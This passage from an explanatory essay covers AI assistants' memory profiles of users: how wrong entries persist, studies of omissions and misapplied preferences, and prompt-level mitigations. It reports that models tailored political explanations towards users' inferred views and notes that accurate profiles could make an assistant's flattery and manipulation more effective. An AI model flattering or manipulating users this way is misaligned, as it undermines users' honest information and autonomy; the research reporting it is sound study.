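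The simulation therefore shows that wrong details can survive and get recorded again. It doesn't cover cases like Dana's, where the entry changes the user's behaviour. An assistant's answers couldn't alter the simulated users' attributes, such as age or place of birth, whereas a real person can develop a taste for lentil curry. In a pilot with eight people, the participants also left most of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected, but they had been told not to state their attributes. No published study appears to have followed a false preference through months of a real person's chats.

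### Harmless errors and harmful accuracy

Errors in user profiles may matter less than they seem to. Collections of real ChatGPT memories suggest that most entries are mundane, and a wrong favourite colour rarely affects anything. People also notice some mistakes. In interviews with users of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person had corrected an invented romantic episode in a fictional character's past. Even the omissions in Cahyono's study didn't clearly lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, including the one with the planted preference. But a capable model can fill gaps in an answer from its own knowledge, unlike a person who has never heard that generators produce carbon monoxide.

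A more fundamental objection is that accurate profiles can also do harm. Jain and colleagues found that models shifted their political explanations towards a user's views only when they had inferred those views correctly. Flattery and manipulation work better on someone the assistant knows well, so correcting a profile's errors could make them more effective. Models also misapply preferences that were recorded correctly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of 40% to 90% between models and people in judging whether and how to use a stored preference.

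A faithful profile is therefore not enough for good behaviour. Some of the most useful safeguards apply when the assistant answers, whether or not the profile entry is true. Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models tested, the share of responses that mentioned such attributes fell from 54% to 12%, with no loss of helpfulness and a small loss of continuity between conversations. Cahyono had models list the essential points before seeing the user's profile, then write the simplified answer around those points. For users recorded as anxious and preferring brevity who also asked for a simple answer, the omission rate fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek.

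General warnings to be careful with memory have a bigger drawback. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, such a warning helped DeepSeek V4 Flash when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but lowered its performance by 13% to 21% on requests where it should have used what it knew about the user.
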